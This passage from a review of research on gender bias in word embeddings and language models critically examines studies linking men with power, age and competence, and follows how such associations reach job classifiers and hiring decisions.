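People draw three conclusions from results like these. The mildest is that the vectors record who holds high positions, which researchers can check by comparing the scores with the share of women in those positions. For ordinary occupations, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* and similar comparisons mostly found a moderate match. It is harder to choose the right comparison for "CEO", because newspapers write far more about the heads of famous companies than about those of small ones. When the GDELT Project asked for famous CEOs, Bing Chat's list included only one woman, Indra Nooyi. Bard gave two lists, one with no women and one in which Meg Whitman was the only woman.

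Rank and sex ratio are also hard to separate. An embedding may associate "boss" with men and "secretary" with women only because more bosses are men and more secretaries are women. To test whether rank itself matters, researchers would have to compare senior and junior jobs that employ the same share of women.

A stronger claim is that the vectors associate men with power itself, whatever the job. Employment figures can't be used to test this. The test requires a measure of power that is independent of gender, such as people's ratings of how much control a word suggests. It must also cover thousands of words, so that a few job titles don't determine the result.

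The boldest claim is that using such systems helps keep men in high positions. To support this causal claim, the evidence would have to show that people or programs decide differently because of the association, and that fewer women get senior jobs as a result.

### Dominance ratings and topics

For the link between men and power, Caliskan and colleagues had a suitable measure. They used a lexicon of about 20,000 English words that people had rated for pleasantness, excitement and dominance, the same three qualities that Osgood used in the 1950s. They then correlated the ratings with each word's gender effect size. A negative number means that the more female words have lower ratings:

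| Rating | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Excitement | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Words closer to men suggest more control, and words closer to women are slightly more pleasant. The second result fits a finding from psychology known as the "women are wonderful" effect. The two results are more striking together, because in the lexicon pleasant words also tend to be dominant ones, with a correlation of 0.49. If women's words are more pleasant, they should be a little more dominant as well, but they are less so. The standard formula for a partial correlation gives the link between female association and dominance among equally pleasant words in GloVe:

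$$\frac{-0.20-0.07\times 0.49}{\sqrt{(1-0.07^2)(1-0.49^2)}}\approx -0.27$$

These correlations are still weak. A correlation of −0.20 accounts for 4% of the variation in rank, and fastText's −0.07 accounts for half a percent. In GloVe the correlation strengthens to −0.28 among words with a large gender effect size, which Caliskan and colleagues present as a sign that the most gendered words are also the most unequal in dominance. But leaving out words with smaller effect sizes tends to strengthen a correlation anyway, so the increase is poor evidence for that claim. The ratings support a general tendency across the vocabulary, but they are not much use for judging any single word.

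Words on the male list form clusters about engineering, big technology companies, sport, religion, and war and violence. "Authority" is in the religious cluster, and "leadership", "minister" and "officers" are in the one about war. The female list has clusters about beauty, cooking, fashion, health and relationships, and two that consist largely of pornographic terms and insults. "Girl", "teen", "Mom" and "Asian" fall into these two because they often appear near such terms on the web. Caliskan and colleagues chose the number of clusters and labelled them after reading the words, so another team might draw the boundaries differently, but it would almost certainly still find the difference in content between the two lists.

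A separate test of technology words is less convincing. Of 965 words that lie close to the names of companies such as Google and Intel, 62% lean male. But about 55% of the 100,000 most frequent words in GloVe also lean male, so technology words are only a little above the general level.

Of the 100 most frequent words, 93 are more associated with men than with women. Caliskan and colleagues call this a masculine default, meaning that ordinary language is mostly about men unless it signals otherwise. Frequent words don't necessarily convey power, so linking men with power requires separate evidence.

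### "Person" and the male default

In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. In fastText vectors trained on 630 billion words of web text, the words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The effect size was medium (0.47), and the average difference in cosine similarity was 0.017.

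Bailey and colleagues found the same pattern after removing words like "he", which might have caused it because writers use them for a person of unknown gender. They also found it with GloVe vectors, with vectors trained on medical text, and after dropping each word in turn. Words for men were not significantly more frequent in the corpus. The association with men was weaker but still present for 538 words that describe character (0.29) and 252 verbs for what people do (0.26).

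They also found that words for women were closer to traits that people consider feminine, such as "compassionate", than to traits they consider masculine, such as "brave", while words for men were about equally close to both. One would expect this if writers treat men as people in general, who can have any trait, and women as a special kind of person.

WEAT can't show whether an embedding stereotypes one sex or both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that words for men have a cosine of 0.13 with both "brave" and "compassionate", while words for women have 0.09 with "brave" and 0.13 with "compassionate". Only women are stereotyped here. WEAT subtracts the women's cosine from the men's for each word, which gives 0.04 for "brave" and 0 for "compassionate", and then subtracts the second result from the first to get 0.04. Now suppose men have 0.13 and 0.11, and women 0.11 and 0.13, so that both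 sexes are stereotyped. The results for the two words are 0.02 and −0.02, and the difference between them is again 0.04.

If "CEO" has a male default, the title alone suggests a man, and a woman needs a label. *How The Story Gets Told*, by the executive-search firm Russell Reynolds, found such labels in text written by language models. Of the confirmed cases of bias, 94% were in descriptions of women. The models called women "female CEO" or presented them as exceptional for breaking barriers, and rarely described men in comparable ways. The 94% is a share of the biased cases, so it doesn't measure how common bias was.

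Being the default is also not the same as having power. Bailey and colleagues argue that treating men as the default leads to rules on health, safety and work that suit men better, but they infer this from other research and don't test it with their vectors. The default also may not carry over to what newer systems write. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, ten language models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

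### Age, status and pay

Seniority is one form of power, and it usually comes with age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, asked whether the internet shows women as younger than men. Age is easier to check than traits such as leadership because official statistics record it. The US workforce has had no clear age difference between women and men since 2009, and workers in occupations with more women are not younger.

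The researchers analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. For their main set, they searched Google for 3,495 occupations and social roles, from "physicist" to "neighbour", and had three people judge the gender and age band of each face. Women looked younger on average. To rule out makeup and the judges' prejudices as explanations, the team also studied celebrities whose birth dates are public. The women were younger than the men by 6.5 years in images from IMDb, 5.4 years in those from Google and 3.3 years in those from Wikipedia.

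The text analysis used nine language models, including static embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe as well as BERT and GPT-4. The main results come from GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019. The analysis used 50 sentences about a male and 50 matching ones about a female, such as "he is a boy" and "she is a girl", and did the same for old and young. Each of the 3,495 categories then got one position on a scale from female to male and another on a scale from young to old. The two positions had a correlation of 0.87. Terms such as "secretary" and "intern" were young and female, while "chairman of the board" and "chief of staff" were older and male.

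The correlation is so high that the two lines may not measure different things. If they run in nearly the same direction through the vector space, every category will get similar positions on both, whatever the reason. The result held up when Guilbeault and colleagues changed the sentences, controlled for word frequency and switched to the other eight models, so an accident of wording is unlikely. For the static vectors, the researchers defined "old" with the words "adult", "senior" and "elder". Since a "senior" executive may be 35, their age scale probably measures rank to some extent. That weakens the conclusion about age but makes the result more relevant to power.

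They tested the link with status separately, and only with the Google images. About 1,000 Americans rated the status of 867 occupations, and the team also used official figures for prestige and pay:

| Men look older than women more often in occupations with … | Correlation |
|---|---|
| higher status, as rated by the public | 0.08 |
| higher official prestige | 0.11 |
| higher earnings | 0.11 |
| a larger pay gap between men and women (link with the size of the age gap) | 0.04 |

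All four associations point the same way and hold after various statistical controls, but the largest accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The tests on pay also count each occupation again for every census year, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Guilbeault and colleagues write that the age gap is "starkest" for jobs with high status and earnings, but "slightly larger" would be more accurate.

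### From skewed output to lasting inequality

The same study has the most direct evidence on whether such associations help inequality persist, because it also measures their effects on people and on a product that businesses use.

In the experiment on people, 459 Americans used Google Images. One group searched for occupations, uploaded a picture of each, and then estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same estimates. People who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 1.75 years lower than the control group did, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man estimated one 0.64 years higher. The control group already thought people in female occupations were 2.15 years younger than people in male ones, and searching for pictures of occupations widened that gap by 0.84 years.

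The experiment randomly assigned which participants searched for occupations, but they chose their own pictures. Someone who imagines librarians as young women may pick a picture to match, so the search may not have caused all of the difference. The evidence on hiring is even weaker. The more male an occupation seemed, the older participants said the ideal new recruit would be, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 jobs. But these answers came from the control group, who had not looked at pictures of occupations, so they reflect existing preferences and can't show how Google affected them. The experiment also used images, so it doesn't show whether reading text from a language model has a similar effect.

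In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write nearly 40,000 résumés for the same 54 occupations. Most requests named the applicant, using one of 16 female and 16 male names that the team had matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The applicants ChatGPT invented for female names were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than those it invented for male names.

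ChatGPT then scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that a system that favours young women and older men could help women into junior jobs while leaving senior ones to men.

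A gap of one point matters only if employers choose from the very top of a ranking. Because ChatGPT wrote the résumés, part of the gap may reflect differences in the experience it invented. To isolate the effect of gender on the scoring, one would have to submit identical résumés under different names.

In a University of California article by Dylan Walsh, Delecourt says that such distortions "could be widening gaps in the labor market", and Guilbeault wonders whether they are becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. That would require skewed output to change employers' decisions, those decisions to change who reaches senior jobs, and the resulting text and pictures to enter the training data of later models. The study supports an earlier step, from training data to output, and shows that images can shift beliefs about age by a year or so, but it doesn't follow real applicants. The full loop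 is plausible, but nobody has yet observed it.

### Who is harmed, and how

Few of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed tried to measure such effects. Thirty were motivated at least partly by allocative harm, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite hypothetical effects on later systems, such as résumé filters, without measuring any. One of the survey's examples is a sentence in which Brunet and colleagues write that embeddings in hiring tools risk "perpetuating problematic biases", without specifying which biases are problematic or for whom.

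Blodgett and colleagues want authors to state what a system does, why that is harmful, in what way and to whom. They also want authors to study the people affected and to draw on research about language and social hierarchy. A score of −0.5 for "CEO" would not be enough. A complete statement, each part of which can be checked, might be that when a recruiter searches for chief executives, women's profiles appear lower although they are equally relevant, and these women get fewer calls.

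Blodgett and colleagues also ask researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, because the labels people use for a group help to fix its place in a hierarchy. On that view, the presence of "girl" in a cluster of pornographic terms is objectionable whether or not it affects hiring.

Other researchers value embeddings because they contain such associations. Bailey and colleagues treat them as a record of the ideas a whole community shares, on a scale no survey could reach. Removing the male lean from "person" would remove what they study. Blodgett and colleagues do not object to this use, and they left studies that measure bias in society through text out of their literature review. The conflict begins when people defend the associations inside a product by saying that they describe society as it is.

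The findings on age weaken that defence, because the vectors contain an age gap that the workforce does not. Even an accurate association between CEOs and men would not have helped a search engine in the GDELT Project's test. Most heads of large companies are men, but all 16 people in the stories were CEOs, so their gender had no bearing on which story was a better match for "ceo".

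## Gender associations in text-embedding models and large language models

The measures described so far need one fixed vector per word, which current systems don't have. BERT's vector for "nurse" changes with the sentence, and a text-embedding model doesn't give a separate vector for each word in a text. The companies behind commercial chatbots usually keep the internal vectors private, so outsiders can study only the chatbots' answers. Each case needs its own way of measuring gender associations.

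### Template sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted WEAT to models that encode sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each test word into several sentences that convey little else, such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there". The model turns each sentence into a vector, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in WEAT.

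These are their effect sizes for the test that compares male and female names with career and family words. Positive numbers link men with careers, and figures in brackets are not significant at the 1% level:

| Model | Single words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, averaged | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| InferSent | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| GenSen | 1.84 | 1.63 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | (0.02) | 0.83 |
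| GPT (2018) | (0.22) | (0.35) |
| BERT | (0.21) | (0.08) |
| ELMo | (−0.45) | (−0.38) |

May and colleagues advise against concluding from the table that the last three models, which are contextual language models, lack the stereotype, because developers trained them on ordinary text without trying to control bias. They also found signs that the test itself was failing. Maths versus arts and science versus arts should give similar results, and with GloVe they do. But the p-values for the two sentence tests were 0.00001 and 0.14 with BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 with GPT. One explanation is that cosine similarity is a poor measure of relatedness in these models. May and colleagues conclude that SEAT can detect bias but can't show that a model has none.

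The researchers also tested the models for a stereotype about women at work. Psychologists have found that people rate women in male-dominated jobs as less competent than men when it is unclear how well they have performed. The researchers put male and female names into "___ is an engineer" and compared the sentences with others about the engineer being competent. After correction for the number of tests, the only significant results came from control sentences that didn't mention engineering. Some models therefore associated women's names less with competence in general, but the test found no additional penalty for engineers.

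Another option is to take only the vector of the word of interest from within the sentence and project it onto a gender direction. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of how BERT handles explicit gender cues, reports that earlier work found gender information spread over hundreds of directions, so projecting onto any single direction captures only part of it.

Researchers still use SEAT despite these problems. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) applied it to a model built for matching jobs with skills. Both this model and the general model it was built from had significant associations between gender and occupation. Further training on job data left the effect about the same on one set of test words and increased it on another, drawn from the European Union's classification of occupations.

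### Filling in a blank

BERT learned by predicting words that its developers had hidden, so it can also estimate how likely "he" or "she" is in a gap. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, based a measure on these probabilities. They first take the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer". Then they blank out the job as well and take the probability of "he" in "___ is a ___", which shows how much the model favours "he" in that kind of sentence anyway. They do the same for "she" and subtract:

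$$\text{score}=\log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{programmer})}{P(\text{he})}-\log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid\text{programmer})}{P(\text{she})}$$

Suppose naming the job raises the probability of "he" from 0.40 to 0.60 and lowers that of "she" from 0.20 to 0.10. "He" becomes 1.5 times as likely and "she" half as likely, so the score is log 1.5 − log 0.5, or about 1.10. Each term has the same form as pointwise mutual information, the quantity in the table that skip-gram implicitly factorizes. The score is therefore closer to a co-occurrence measure than to cosine similarity.

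On BERT, this method gave significant results where WEAT did not. Brackets again mark figures that are not significant at the 1% level:

| Men associated with | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Probability score on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| career rather than family | 1.81 | (0.50) | 1.13 |
| maths rather than arts | (1.06) | (0.68) | 0.85 |
| science rather than arts | 1.25 | (0.88) | 0.96 |

Kurita and colleagues conclude that their method is more sensitive. That is probably right for career and family, but for science the two BERT scores are almost equal and only the significance differs. The two scores also use different words as well as different formulas. Many of WEAT's original words made ungrammatical sentences, so for the probability score the researchers replaced them with clear gender words such as "he", "she", "men" and "women".

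Kurita and colleagues then scored job titles from a Maryland county's payroll, using the 1,000 highest-paid entries as a sample of prestigious work. Of these, 88.5% were more strongly associated with "he", as were 80.0% of a list of positive character traits, 78.9% of negative traits and 84.0% of technical skills. Most of the figure for well-paid jobs therefore seems to reflect a general lean toward "he" that the correction failed to remove. They give no figure for low-paid jobs, which would be the natural comparison.

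Newer language models generate text from left to right, so researchers examine the probabilities of the next words instead. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) tested the open model Apertus-8B with unfinished sentences such as "After receiving their degree, Lisa wants to become a". Female names led to "nurse" and "teacher" with high probability, and male names to "professional", followed by words such as "soccer player". The pattern had exceptions, such as "lawyer", which was more likely after female names (about 60% to 40%).

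### Commercial embedding models

The 2024 comparison by Rakivnenko and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. Its nine models came from AI21, Amazon, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Cohere, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Voyage AI and the Technical University of Darmstadt. The researchers scored 58 occupations, from "accountant" to "writer", and the models differed on ordinary jobs as well as on words of status such as "CEO":

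| Model | Most female | Most male | Approximate range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage 01 | socialite, secretary, nanny | mechanic, chief, skipper | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| AI21 v1 | nurse, nanny, housekeeper | captain, maestro, mechanic | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Amazon Titan | secretary, hairdresser, nurse | maestro, manager, captain | −0.10 to 0.15 |
| Darmstadt's DistilBERT | housekeeper, nurse | philosopher, janitor, magician | −0.20 to 0.50 |

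Rakivnenko and colleagues treat the last column as a ranking of bias and advise businesses to take it into account. However, the ranges are hard to compare because cosines vary more in some embedding models than in others. In a model where any two words have a cosine between 0.7 and 0.9, a difference of 0.02 may be large. The choice of occupations also makes finding stereotypes more likely, because the list includes nearly all of the 24 most gendered words from Bolukbasi and colleagues' ranking, even "protege" and "skipper". For some occupations, the direction of the association depended on the gender pair, as Zhang and colleagues had found for static vectors. In Cohere's model, "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" leaned female with girl–boy and male with woman–man.

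A newer comparison avoids the problem of scale by using the single-category form of WEAT, which divides by the spread of the cosines. Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo (2025), in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, applied it to 100,000 frequent words in five models. They also picked out 622 words that all five models place close to the names of big technology companies. Their counts give these shares of words that lean male:

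| Model | All 100,000 words | Technology words |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 86% | 90% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 71% | 81% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 67% | 81% |
| BGE-M3 | 54% or 46% | 48% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 37% | 31% |

The study's chart and table give contradictory figures for BGE-M3, apparently with the sexes swapped. For the other models, the second column needs to be read against the first. In Microsoft's model, 86% of the vocabulary leans male, which is more likely to result from the 16 reference words, such as "she" and "his", than from 86,000 separate stereotypes. The share of technology words that lean male is only four percentage points higher. The difference is 10 points in Google's model and 14 in Cohere's, while in OpenAI's model technology words lean female slightly more often than other words do.

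OpenAI's model therefore differs from the others, but it still has a gender skew, and it leans female. About 20,000 words have a large female effect size, compared with about 6,600 that have a large male one. Chuthamsatid and colleagues also sorted the most gendered frequent words into clusters and had GPT-3.5 label them. In all five models, fashion and beauty appeared among the female clusters and men's names among the male ones. "Business & Leadership" was a male cluster in Microsoft's model, but "Business & Services" was a female one in OpenAI's.

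Languages with gendered job titles allow a more direct test, because the male and female forms of a title should get the same result. *Mind the Gap* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2025) tested five embedding models on German pairs such as "Autor" and "Autorin" (male and female author). For each title, the system retrieved the five nearest codes from Germany's official classification of occupations. The two forms got different lists in 54% to 82% of cases. This overstates the practical effect, because a single changed code can make two lists differ. Whether the list included the correct code is a better measure. OpenAI's model included it most often, in 62% of cases, but with a gap of up to 18 percentage points in favour of female titles. IBM's model included it in 51% of cases, with little difference between male and female titles.

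### Reading gender from a model's activations

As a large language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, each list has 2,880 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from the activations, such as whether the user is a woman. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used the same principle when they trained a classifier to guess gender from encoded biographies. A linear probe amounts to a direction in the space of activations, much like the gender direction in word vectors, except that researchers learn it from labelled examples instead of calculating it from pairs such as she–he.

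Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained such probes on four open models: Magistral (France), Qwen3 (China), and GPT-OSS and OLMo2 (both United States). They wrote 2,500 messages in which users stated their gender, race and class, and translated a quarter of the messages into ten other languages. Each message also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that detecting the words alone would not be enough to identify the user's attributes. On new messages, the probes separated women from men almost perfectly in the three larger models and slightly less well in OLMo2.

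The researchers then applied the same probes to messages that gave only an occupation. They used 50 jobs, each worded in 25 ways, and compared the probe's output with the percentage of women in each job in US figures. The rank correlations were 0.87 for Qwen3, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. So mentioning a job shifts the activations in the same direction as stating a gender would, and by more for jobs with a more uneven sex ratio. These correlations are close to the 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues found with GloVe in 2017. Like that figure, they can't show whether a model exaggerates the real imbalance.

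Because OLMo2's training data are public, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could compare the model's gender associations with its training text, which is impossible with most models. They took up to a thousand passages about each occupation from a sample of the data and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing the job. The share of women in these passages had a correlation of 0.80 with the gender that the probe measured in the model. This agrees with the research on static vectors, where the associations also come from the text, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that it is only a correlation.

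A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the gender direction affects the output, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added it to the activations while the model was generating text, a technique called steering. When they asked a model to guess whether the user's name was Luna or Max, the guesses shifted from one name to the other as they increased the steering strength. The direction therefore affects at least this kind of answer, though guessing a first name is close to guessing gender.

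The study's test of career advice is closer to real use. The prompts offered two jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, and asked which suited the user better. When users stated their gender, GPT-5 declined over 98% of the time and asked for more context. It did answer when the prompt instead listed a sport the user played, presented as a fact remembered from an earlier conversation. With sports associated with men, it recommended the male job in 82.7% of cases. For sports associated with women, the study reports 62.5% but describes the figure in two ways. The text calls it the share of male jobs, which would make the effect of the sport about 20 percentage points. A chart caption suggests it is the share of stereotypical jobs, which would mean GPT-5 recommended the male job in only 37.5% of cases and the effect was about 45 points.

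On either reading, the sport changed the advice, but it is less clear that an inference about gender caused the change. A model might connect boxing directly with work as a guard and dance with work as a teacher. To rule this out, the researchers would have to block the gender direction and see whether the advice still differed, which they can't do with GPT-5 because its activations aren't public.

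### A direction for competence

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction that represents how expert the user seems, and then tested whether gender affects it. They wrote one set of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and another such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The expertise direction e is the average activation for the first set minus the average for the second. The expertise score of a prompt is the projection of its last activation h onto this direction:

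$$E=\frac{h\cdot e}{|e|}$$

To check that the direction e affects a model's answers, they steered three small open models (two versions of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3) on 2,000 questions from 20 professions. Adding e made the answers harder to read, with longer sentences and rarer words, and subtracting it made them simpler. Without steering, the score was, as expected, higher when users named a profession relevant to the question, and higher for adults than for children.

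The direction also affected decisions. The models read 111 résumés for an IT position and answered whether to hire each candidate. These are the percentages of candidates hired:

| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Llama 3 only partly fits the idea that the direction represents competence. Without steering, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, and its decisions were more closely related to directions for adaptability and teamwork.

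Fuentes and Mueller conclude that gender, race and income influence a model's representation of competence even when the output shows no difference, but their evidence on gender is weaker than this conclusion suggests. When they added phrases such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man" to the questions, they found no significant differences by gender or race, according to the caption of their main chart. Gaps between women and men appeared within individual professions, but varied by profession and model. Some differences also contradicted the usual stereotype. In the larger Gemma model, Black and Hispanic women had higher expertise scores than other groups, and white men had considerably lower ones. With the résumés, neither hiring rates nor expertise scores differed significantly between male and female names.

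The experiment therefore shows that these models have an internal direction related to expertise and that moving along it can change who gets hired. It is still unknown whether a candidate's gender moves a model along this direction. The experiment also used only three small models and a few fixed sentence patterns, which is a narrow basis for claims about the much larger systems in use.

### Direct questions and word associations

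Developers train chatbots to avoid prejudiced answers, and on standard tests the chatbots mostly do. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions in one benchmark. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when the researchers asked it to sort words, its answers reflected stereotypes.

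Their Word Association Test gives a model a shuffled list of words and two names or labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and asks it to write one of the two after each word. The score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)}+\frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)}-1$$

where a is the female label, b the male one, X_a and X_b are the words stereotypically linked with each, and N counts the pairings. In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", of which five were arts or humanities. It assigned seven to "boy", of which five were sciences or maths. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 means no stereotype and 1 a perfect one.

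Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2. They looked for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found 19. On gender, the models were moderately more likely to assign women to home, the humanities and words for powerlessness, such as "supporter". Larger models tended to have stronger associations. None of the models refused to sort the words.

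A second test measured bias in decisions. A model wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. The bias was weaker in these decisions than in the word lists, and it shrank further when the model considered one person at a time. GPT-4 said yes 91% of the time when asked only whether a female student should study science. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from comparing two people, and real decisions such as shortlisting often involve comparisons.

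The researchers also found that the word lists predicted the decisions. A one-unit increase in the association score, the distance from no stereotype to a perfect one, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so writing "management" next to "Ben" in the first task may have influenced its decision in the second. The result therefore doesn't show that the two tests would agree if done separately.

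Bai and colleagues suggest that direct answers and associations differ because safety training suppresses overt statements of bias but leaves the underlying associations in place. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that for race the training makes the problem worse, because aligned models often fail to represent race internally and so have nothing to correct for. This explanation doesn't transfer easily to gender, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could read gender from the activations of models that had been through such training.

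The model may also be treating the sorting task as a request for stereotypes. The instructions offer no neutral answer, and someone asked to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" and "office" might well guess that the exercise is about gender stereotypes. In an example in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT sorted words in a stereotyped way, then pointed out the bias as soon as the user asked "could you be wrong?" In a similar check by Bai and colleagues, however, GPT-4 reviewed its own responses and mostly failed to identify a problem.

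More recent models still show the effect, at least outside gender. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used a version of the test on seven models and found that all of them link Dutch street slang with names common among people with a migration background. The link was strongest in larger and newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. When the prompt named the ethnic groups, the scores rose, coming close to the maximum in the larger models. This result fits better with the idea that models treat the task as a sorting exercise and do it more consistently when the categories are clear. Safety training that suppressed stereotypes whenever a group was mentioned would be expected to lower the scores.

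Training against bias may not explain every difference between models' output and the actual workforce either. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* found that chatbots' stories contain a surplus of women in many jobs. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* found a similar surplus in a model before any such training. The model overestimated the share of women in nearly all of 84 occupations, compared with US employment figures.

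### Do association tasks measure the same thing as WEAT?

WEAT and the sorting task are both adapted from the Implicit Association Test and compare two groups with two sets of words, but they treat weak associations differently. WEAT averages cosines that are each computed separately. The sorting task requires the model to choose a name for each word. If the model assigns "Ben" a slightly higher probability for every office word and always writes the likelier name, its score is as high as if the preference were overwhelming. The model's earlier answers also remain in its context, so one choice can influence the next.

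Bai and colleagues compared bias in GPT-4's responses to prompts with bias in embeddings. They could not get GPT-4's own vectors, so they calculated WEAT scores from OpenAI's text-embedding models, using the same prompts as sentences. Across single prompts, the correlation between the two measures was 0.36, so one accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. When they averaged the prompts for each stereotype, the correlation rose to 0.72, or about half of the variation. The two measures thus roughly match on which stereotypes are strong but often differ on individual prompts. Some of the difference may arise because GPT-4 and the embedding models are separate systems.

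To remove that problem, the researchers repeated the comparison within one open model, Llama 3 8B. The measures again agreed for whole stereotypes but not for single prompts. The word lists predicted the model's decisions better than the vectors did, partly because the decision tasks were designed to use the same groups and themes as the word lists. The sorting task is therefore the more relevant test for a chatbot that recommends people for jobs. It provides little information about a search engine that ranks résumés by cosine similarity, because such a system never writes an answer and safety training of the chatbot doesn't change its vectors.

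## Biased results in classification, coreference, translation and search

A program that guesses people's jobs from their biographies offers a simple way to follow gender from a vector to a result. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built one that averages the fastText vectors of the distinct words in a biography. For each job, it then takes the dot product of that average with a list of weights, a, learned from earlier biographies. A higher result makes the job more likely. If a biography has n distinct words and "she" replaces "he", the score for a job changes by

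$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\,a\cdot(v_{\text{she}}-v_{\text{he}})$$

This is the same calculation as the projection on the gender direction, with the classifier's weights in place of the occupation word's vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the biography has 50 distinct words and the dot product for "surgeon" is −20. The score then falls by 20/50 = 0.4. In this type of classifier, that multiplies the odds by 0.67, so a 60% chance of "surgeon" becomes 50%.

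The classifier learns its weights from the biographies and does not use the vector for "surgeon", so an association score for job titles would not reflect any bias learned from the biographies. A search engine that compares a query with a page by cosine similarity does use the job title's vector directly.

### Predicting jobs from biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from professor (118,400) to rapper (1,406). The researchers deleted the first sentence of each biography because it names the job. They inferred gender from the pronouns, so the data include only women and men.

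Their main measure is the true positive rate, which is the same quantity as recall: of the women who are surgeons, for example, the share that the program labels as surgeons. The gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men. It tended to be negative in jobs with few women and positive in jobs with many. The researchers compared three programs, and ran each with and without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr":

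| Program | Correlation of gap with share of women in the job | Same, without gender words | Predictions that change when gender words are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the words present | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Average of fastText vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Neural network on fastText vectors | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The first program uses no word vectors but shows much the same pattern as the other two, so a gap can arise without an embedding. Averaged vectors do make the predictions more sensitive to swapping "he" and "she". The neural network starts from the same vectors but is the least sensitive of the three, so how a system uses its vectors matters at least as much as the gender information in them.

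The gap also makes an existing imbalance worse. Of 1,000 surgeons in the test data, about 146 are women and 854 are men. The word-list program recognises 54.5% of the women, or about 80, and 71% of the men, or about 606. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it recognises. In general,

$$\frac{\text{women found}}{\text{men found}}=\frac{\text{women}}{\text{men}}\times\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{men}}}$$

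so whenever the smaller group also has the lower true positive rate, its share shrinks. If the surgeons found became the candidates for another round at the same rates, women would make up 9.2% of the next group and 7.2% of the one after. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds, letting the gap widen as the share of women fell, and the imbalances kept growing. Real professions also take in new people who never passed through the classifier, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. And a surgeon whom a program mislabels loses something only if a recruiter relies on the label.

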